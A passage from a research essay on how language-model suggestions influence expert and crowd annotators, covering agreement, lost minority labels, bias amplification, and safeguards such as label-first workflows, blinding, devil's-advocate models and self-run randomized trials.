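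*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) shows that trained assessors' own labels can be the weaker ones. The study used data from an annual evaluation of search technology run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. They gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its label first, although the two conditions covered different topics.

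Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch, matching GPT-4o on about half and the original assessor on about a third. Some assessors had apparently overlooked information in the middle or at the end of a long passage. Adopting GPT-4o's labels for these 537 items would have increased agreement with the new judge, but that is only one person's opinion.

Model suggestions may be especially useful for catching labels that annotators miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled more than 10,000 short texts for clues about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. For most labels, they had often found only about half of the cases that an expert later accepted. A language model caught some of the rest, including a text in which an Italian speaker complained that something didn't look vegetarian. The estimate of about half comes from items on which the annotators and the model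 disagreed, so it probably overstates how much the annotators missed in the full dataset.

Assisted labels can also be just as accurate as unassisted ones when clear rules settle most cases. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators mark the grammatical structure of Czech sentences. Without other aids, the annotators got 94.5% of words completely right when correcting a parser's output and 94.3% when starting from scratch. The parser alone was right on about 91% of words in similar text, so the annotators evidently didn't just accept its output. Labels for people's motives leave much more room for interpretation than grammatical labels do.

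### A rare motive becomes common

Many researchers label text to count how often something occurs. In the New York data, people labeling without help chose "basing decisions on data" as a motive for a health decision in 4 of the 200 excerpts. With GPT-4's plain list, the count rose to 19. This moved the motive from the rarest of three personal motives to a tie for second place. A health department relying on the assisted labels could have concluded that data mattered much more to residents' decisions than the unassisted labels suggested.

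The published F1 scores for this label, 0.36 and 0.81, imply that GPT-4 suggested it 18 times. An appendix table lists 12 suggestions, but that number doesn't fit the scores. The majority chose the label in 4 of those 18 excerpts without help and in 15 with help. After five people had reviewed every excerpt with help, the majority had therefore chosen the label nearly the same number of times as GPT-4. Either total could still be wrong.

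Suggestions may also have shifted the mix of labels in the 2021 experiment on German tweets. Students without suggestions labeled 40% of their tweets "unrelated" and 35% "comment", while students with suggestions from the fixed model labeled 33% and 42% that way. That model had learned from expert-labeled tweets with shares of about 27% and 45%, so the labels made with suggestions were closer to the experts' proportions. The suggestions may have improved the students' labels, drawn them toward the model's predictions, or both. The groups labeled different random tweets and had only seven students each, so individual habits may explain part of the difference.

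A total, like an average, keeps any bias that the labels share. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agreed more with one another than with human annotations, which suggests that they share biases. Across all the concepts it tested, models with higher F1 scores were not significantly less biased, so a team can't rely on the highest-scoring model for accurate counts.

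Researchers can sometimes correct a model's labels statistically by comparing them with a smaller set of human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) points out that this can't remove systematic errors that the human labels share. If the human labelers had seen the model's suggestions, the correction may leave much of the model's bias in place.

Rankings can be less sensitive than counts to how the labels were made. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared rankings of 77 sets of search results from the same evaluation that Thakur and colleagues studied. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.89 between the ranking based on GPT-4o's labels alone and the ranking based on assessors' unassisted labels. It was 0.87 between the GPT-4o ranking and the ranking based on labels from assessors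 who had seen GPT-4o's. Having people edit the model's labels did not clearly improve the overall ranking.

Developers usually care most about the best systems, though, and agreement was weaker there. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports a tau of only 0.56 between human and model labels among the top 15 systems. The system that ranked first under human labels ranked sixth under the model's. With so few search topics, some of this disagreement could be noise. In the assisted procedure, assessors also never saw the roughly 40% of passages that GPT-4o had judged irrelevant, so they couldn't correct any mistakes among them.

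### More agreement, fewer minority labels

Raters who see the same suggestion agree more, even if none of them understands the task better. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on German tweets, agreement, measured with a multi-rater form of kappa, was 0.48 among students without suggestions and 0.78 among those who saw suggestions from the fixed model. The four experts who had written the guidelines reached only 0.54 on the larger set that included these tweets.

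The students are very unlikely to have understood the guidelines better than the people who wrote them. Their accuracy rose too, but only because nearly all of the model's suggestions on these tweets were right. Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers should treat agreement among assisted raters as a sign of reliability only if they have reason to think the model's interpretation is more correct than people's.

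The loss of disagreement matters most when a dataset is supposed to preserve it. A team might record the ibuprofen answer as two-thirds "safe" and one-third "unsafe" so that a model trained on the data learns to treat similar answers as contested. If the nephrologist defers to the model's suggestion of "safe", the record becomes 100% "safe", and the trained model learns to treat such answers as uncontested.

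Suppose three experts label each of 100 similar answers, and in each case a nephrologist dissents by choosing "unsafe". A third of the 300 labels are then "unsafe". If the nephrologists instead adopt the model's suggestion of "safe" in 60 cases, the share falls to 13%. Publishing every individual label normally preserves minority views that a majority vote would hide, but it can't recover these 60 dissents because nobody recorded them.

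Majority voting already favors models to some extent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared models with groups of three people, none of whom had seen a model's label. The models agreed more with the majority label than with the individual people. The researchers warn that the majority may override defensible minority readings. Assisted labeling can remove such readings before anyone counts the votes.

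Having a model imitate different annotators to restore the lost variety would be risky. *Beyond Consensus* describes such simulations as methodologically limited and warns that models' judgments compress human disagreement. The lost variety may not come mainly from one demographic group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no strong demographic bias in models' labels. Disagreement among the human annotators best predicted whether a model's label would differ from an annotator's. Model suggestions could therefore remove the most dissent from contested items, though the study didn't test assisted labeling.

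Some of the shift may be reversible. In *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023), showing annotators a proposed class for an image changed how often they chose it, and a statistical correction brought the proportions of labels closer to those chosen without proposals. Such a correction can't recover the nephrologist's reason, because it adjusts only the proportions.

### What does a new model learn from these labels?

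In a direct test, experts would label the same items with and without a language model's suggestions. Researchers would then train identical models on the two sets of labels and compare both against independent reference labels. No published experiment seems to have done this with a current language model and an expert panel.

Beck and colleagues came closest in 2021, when they trained models on their student groups' labels and tested how well these models transferred to other groups. They concluded from the results that the data were of good quality. But the groups had mostly labeled different tweets, and predicting another group's labels doesn't show that either group was right.

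Evidence from image labeling suggests that incomplete assisted labels can still be useful. In *Efficient imaging and computer vision detection of two cell shapes*, researchers marked cotton fibers by hand on one set of images, which took 8.8 minutes and produced about 65 labels per image. On another set, they checked a detection model's proposals, which took 2.9 minutes and produced about 35 labels per image. The 2,029 proposals yielded 1,969 final labels, so the researchers may have missed fibers that the detector also missed. The second set may also have contained fewer fibers. Adding the assisted labels still improved the detector, but the researchers didn't compare them with manual labels for the same images.

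A small bias in the labels can also grow during training. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, when the correct share was 50%. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled the groups "more sad" 65% of the time. The same classifier reached 96% accuracy when trained on correct labels, so the bias came from the human answers and training amplified it.

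That bias came from people rather than from a model's suggestions. If suggestions similarly biased an expert dataset, a model trained on it might exaggerate the bias and then pass it on when assisting the next panel. Nobody appears to have tested this loop with expert panels.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers publish little about how often their expert labelers see a model's answer before choosing their own, or about how this changes the data. Upadhyay and colleagues quote Microsoft researchers as saying that the company's search engine, Bing, has used language models alongside expert labelers for most of its offline evaluations since late 2022. This confirms that the practice exists in industry, but does not show how much the experts' labels depend on the models'.

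*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes helping human raters with model-written critiques. It warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer to the model every time, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved. It also describes combining separate labels from people and models.

Two experiments tested model assistance on items where a model had low confidence, the ones a team would most likely send to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's outputs usually adopted its wrong answers. But they were no less accurate on those items than people without help, so many might have made a mistake anyway.

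## How can a panel use a model and keep its own judgment?

Once an expert has adopted a model's label, nobody can tell what that expert would have chosen alone. A panel can avoid this by recording its labels before the model's output appears. It can also change what experts see afterwards, for example by hiding which label came from the model or having the model argue for the other side. Experiments, mostly with laypeople, support some of these safeguards, while others are recommendations or working habits.

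### Label first, look second

In its *WhoSaidIt* project, the language-learning company Duolingo labeled short texts for clues about the speaker. One trained annotator for each of eleven languages labeled a difficult set of texts without seeing the model's labels. A senior expert then checked a random sample, along with selected texts on which the annotator and the model disagreed. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it.

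The team chose this procedure because studies by Choi and colleagues and by Schroeder and colleagues had found that suggestions can shift people's labels. No comparison group saw the suggestions first, so the project shows that the procedure is workable but not how much it helps. The models still had some influence on the annotators, because GPT-4o had helped the team work out the guidelines and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disagreements with older labels largely determined which texts the annotators received.

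In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar order for panels of several experts. (Thomson is a family of language models that Thomson Reuters built with a focus on legal, tax and news work.) Working alone, the experts first label a small trial batch chosen to include many borderline cases. They compare answers, and the team clarifies the guidelines. They then label the full set separately and discuss only the disputed items. If two experts can't agree, a neutral expert whom the team named in advance decides, so the one who argues longer doesn't win by default. Chen and colleagues say this workflow has been effective in practice, but they give no figures. Only people take part in the discussion, so a team that wants a model's opinion would have to add it after the experts have labeled independently.

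They do recommend using a language model before labeling starts, to draft the guidelines and check them for weaknesses such as ambiguous definitions. In a review they cite, 77% of guidelines for human evaluation had at least one such weakness. The panel still assigns every label without the model's help, but a mistake the model introduces into the guidelines could affect all of the labels.

With label-first software, the record of the ibuprofen case would show two first labels of "safe" and one of "unsafe", even if the physicians later changed them. The team could measure how often the physicians agreed without help and see who changed their label after reading the model's reason. It could also return to the first labels if the model turned out to be unreliable.

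Experts who label a case before seeing the model's answer may still change a correct label to a wrong one. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the dermatology physicians all answered alone first, yet where the model was wrong they gave up 35% of their correct answers. In the clinician trial, physicians who answered first did not score clearly better or worse overall than those who saw the model's opinion first. Labeling first is therefore a good way to keep a usable record, but there is little evidence that it makes the final labels more accurate.

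Software should lock the first label and save any revision separately. It should collect first labels for a whole batch before showing any of the model's suggestions. Otherwise, a physician who has just read the model's warning about kidneys may apply it to the next item, and the first label for that item will not be fully independent of the model.

### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

An adjudicator choosing between a colleague's label and a model's might favor one because of its source. Hiding the names removes this cue. The adjudicator might also favor whichever label is listed first, and random order keeps this bias from consistently helping the model. Suppose an adjudicator picks the first label in 55% of close cases. If the software always lists the model's label first, the adjudicator picks it in 55 of every 100 close cases. With random order, that falls to about 50. The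 order still affects some individual decisions, but it no longer tilts the dataset toward the model. *Peerify* used both hidden names and random order for its arbiter.

*Peerify* didn't compare blinded arbitration with open arbitration, so its results don't show what either measure achieved. Schroeder and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about hiding the source, since their annotators mostly accepted GPT-4's suggestions whether or not they were labeled as AI-generated. Hiding the source may therefore make little difference when people see only one suggestion, at least among crowdworkers.

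Both measures take almost no expert time, but hiding names can remove useful information, such as the fact that a kidney specialist chose "unsafe". A long, well-organized paragraph may still reveal that the model wrote it. A team could edit all the reasons to a similar length and style, but the editor would then have the same power over emphasis as a summarizer.

### Showing alternatives and confidence

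An expert who sees a single suggested label may anchor on it. A model could instead list several candidate labels or make a case for each. For the ibuprofen answer, it might write that a few days at a normal dose rarely harms healthy adults, and also that the chatbot should have asked about kidney disease and diuretics. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar proposal for a system that presents evidence for and against each option.

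Two arguments take longer to read than one, and giving them equal space can make a settled question look open. If a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose, the physicians don't need to read an argument for labeling the response "safe". Two-sided arguments make more sense for items where the physicians' first labels differ.

Some systems also show the model's confidence, which helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that labels given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. In the radiology study, the chatbots' confidence ratings had almost no relationship to accuracy. Showing such ratings to experts would be risky because, as Chiang and colleagues note, a model's confidence can influence how much people trust it.

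A model can be well calibrated across a whole dataset and still be overconfident on the items that experts dispute. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 200 labels, and 180 of them are right. The physicians had agreed on 160 of these items, and the model is right on 156 of those. That leaves 24 right out of the 40 disputed items, or 60%, although the screen shows 90%. A team should check calibration on disputed items with known answers, and hide the model's stated confidence if it can't.

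### A model that argues the other side

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view to test it. This could help a panel that takes advice from a model. In an experiment, Chiang and colleagues found that groups relied on an AI's recommendations more than individuals did, even when the recommendations were wrong.

In 2024, they gave the role to GPT-3.5-turbo. They recruited 350 people through Prolific and put them in 120 groups of two or three. Each group judged whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and the dataset recorded whether each one did. Participants first made their own predictions, then saw one from RiskComp, a statistical model. After discussing the case in a chat, they predicted again, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

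The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few prior offenses. It was right on 37.5% of the experiment's cases from this group and 62.5% of the other cases.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5-turbo argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion, replying whenever someone defended the view it opposed.

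Only the version that kept debating RiskComp's prediction significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no advocate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardized scale, or at most about seven percentage points, which is roughly half a case in eight. It was barely significant (p = 0.047) and would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons with the control group.

However, no version of the advocate significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The accuracy gain came mainly from the kinds of defendants included in RiskComp's training data, so there is no clear evidence that the advocate helped where RiskComp was least reliable. GPT-3.5-turbo had RiskComp's prediction but no information about which defendants were missing from RiskComp's training data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that it might do better with this information.

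Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the model's arguments may not have been convincing enough, or that the challenge may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. The experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since these two versions had only 40 groups between them.

The debating version had drawbacks too. Groups that had it wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. Their members rated their own performance lowest, although their groups were the most accurate. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than the control group did (3.8 compared with 4.4 on a five-point scale). Some participants decided to ignore the model when it repeated itself. When it kept bringing up facts that weren't in the case file, some made fun of it and a few became frustrated.

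The debating model's opposition may not have caused the whole gain. Without being told to, the model also sometimes invited quiet members to speak or corrected a misread fact, and a neutral facilitator could do the same.

A newer model would probably argue better, which could be dangerous on an expert panel. If the model's suggestions are right 90% of the time, an advocate that always opposes them defends the wrong label on nine items out of ten. A panel could limit the risk by using the advocate only on items that divide its members and by having it ask questions instead of asserting a label. On the ibuprofen item, the nephrologist already sincerely disagrees. Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their objections were more effective than appointed advocates, so the nephrologist's reason may work better than an invented one.

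#### Does it help the person who disagrees?

Later experiments looked at dissenters' experience. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member who disagreed with them. In one condition, a model regularly questioned the majority's view, which made the atmosphere more flexible and the discussion more satisfying.

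In another condition, the junior member could also send the model private messages. The model paraphrased these and posted them as its own, mixed with counterarguments it had generated, so that nobody could tell which were which. Junior members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, so hiding who disagrees doesn't necessarily protect them. The study focused on participants' experience and workload, and doesn't show whether either condition led to better decisions.

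Interviews in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) point to a similar trade-off. One junior member felt less alone because a model had also disagreed with the group. Another thought that deciding without AI would take less energy if the outcome was going to be the same.

### A trial a panel can run on itself

Results from laypeople and older models can't tell a particular panel how its own model affects it. But the panel can find out with a randomized trial, using items with independently verified answers:

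1. The three physicians label every item alone, and software locks these first labels.
2. For each item, the software randomly decides whether the physicians will look at it again with the model's label and reason or without them.
3. The physicians keep or change their labels. The software saves both versions and the time spent.
4. The team counts corrections, where the majority label was wrong at first and right at the end, separately from new errors, where it was right at first and wrong at the end.

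The arm without the model shows how many mistakes the physicians would correct just by rereading. All three physicians see the same version of an item because the same advice can lead them to the same mistake, which affects the majority label.

Suppose each arm has 600 items, and the first majority label is right on 80% of them:

| | Second look without the model | Second look with the model |
|---|---|---|
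| Right at first | 480 | 480 |
| Corrections | 12 | 54 |
| New errors | 12 | 24 |
| Right at the end | 480 (80%) | 510 (85%) |

The model improves accuracy by five percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 8.3. Counting only the final labels would hide the 24 new errors.

The team should also score the model alone, which takes no expert time. Suppose only the model was right on 90 of the 600 assisted items, and only the panel's first label was right on 60. The panel would then have adopted 60% of the model's good corrections and 40% of its harmful ones. The model alone would also label 510 items correctly, so the panel's final labels would be no more accurate than the model's.

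#### Planting wrong suggestions

A better model might be wrong on only 12 of the 480 items the panel first labeled correctly, which is too few to measure how well the physicians resist its mistakes. The team can add 100 verified items on which it deliberately shows a wrong suggestion. If the panel first labeled 80 of these correctly and then gave up 20 of those labels, the rate of giving up correct labels is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 35%. These items belong in a separate analysis, because including them in the main one would make the model look worse than it is.

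The planted mistakes should resemble the model's real ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, workers caught garbled numbers far more often than errors they could recognize only by using the labeling rules, so a trial full of obvious errors would make a panel look more careful than it is. The physicians should know beforehand that some suggestions will be wrong, even though this may make them more alert than usual. Afterwards, they should learn which suggestions were wrong.

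#### Finding verified items

Scans with biopsy results would work well. The ibuprofen answer has no outside check, but the team could write chatbot answers with unmistakable errors, such as a tenfold overdose. These would test only clear cases. Without any verified answers, the trial can measure how much the model changes the labels, but not whether it improves them.

The panel also has to hide the verified items from anyone who adjusts the model's instructions. He and colleagues hid their evaluation labels from the software that rewrote their codebook.

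#### How many items does it take?

Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level. If it compares only the final labels, the number of items needed in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 7.85 follows from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. This gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 903 items per arm, or about 1,800 in total.

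The first labels reduce this number because the team can analyze how each item's label changed, and most labels don't change. If c is the share of corrections and e the share of new errors, the variance of the change is

v = c + e − (c − e)²

In the example, v is 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.05² = 0.1275 with the model and 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 without it. The trial needs 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.04) / 0.0025 ≈ 526 items per arm, or about 1,050 in total. The 1,200 items in the example leave some margin.

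A ten-point change is much easier to detect. If the model led to 14% corrections and 4% new errors, about 165 items per arm would be enough. A trial of that size could easily miss a five-point change, so a nonsignificant result wouldn't show that the model is harmless.

### Do the safeguards use up the time saved?

A full trial of the model can take more expert time than the model later saves. Suppose a first label takes each physician two minutes and a second look takes one. With three physicians and 1,300 items, including the planted ones, the trial takes 11,700 expert minutes, or 195 hours. If the model later saves each physician one minute per item, the panel saves three expert minutes per item and has to label 3,900 items to recover the time. On a smaller dataset, the panel would lose time overall.

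The result also applies only to the model tested, which may be retired. By the time Duolingo's researchers tested the public part of their dataset, Anthropic had retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that helped select the texts. A panel that switches models needs at least a smaller trial of the new one.

In everyday work, experts who label an item before seeing the model's suggestion save no time on that label. The model can still improve accuracy for a modest amount of extra time if the panel consults it only on disputed items. If three physicians each spend two minutes on each of 1,000 items, the labeling takes 6,000 minutes. With disagreement on 22.5% of the items, as in HealthBench, a one-minute second look by all three at each disputed item adds 675 minutes, or about 11%.

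The objection holds only if the model would save time without the safeguards, which isn't always true. Suggestions sped up the policy experts in *The LLM Effect* but saved no time for the annotators studied by Schroeder and colleagues. Experts may also work fast because they have stopped checking the suggestions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests that people who try to finish a task as quickly as possible may be more likely to rely too heavily on a model. It describes how to achieve appropriate reliance as an open question.

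Expert time may be more useful when it goes into the guidelines. Duolingo turned its refined guidelines into instructions for a model, and labeling that had taken annotators about two weeks now takes about three hours. The time is saved because the model does this routine labeling itself, not because it assists a panel, and the speed doesn't show that its labels are as good as the annotators'.

A team that wants assisted labels for most items can still require experts to label a random tenth of the items independently before they see the model's suggestions. At the speeds assumed above, 1,000 items would take 3,600 expert minutes, compared with 6,000 without the model and 3,000 with suggestions on everything. The team would keep four-fifths of the time saved and could check whether the suggestions were shifting labels in one direction. But if the ibuprofen answer were among the other 900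 items, the nephrologist's independent label would not be recorded.
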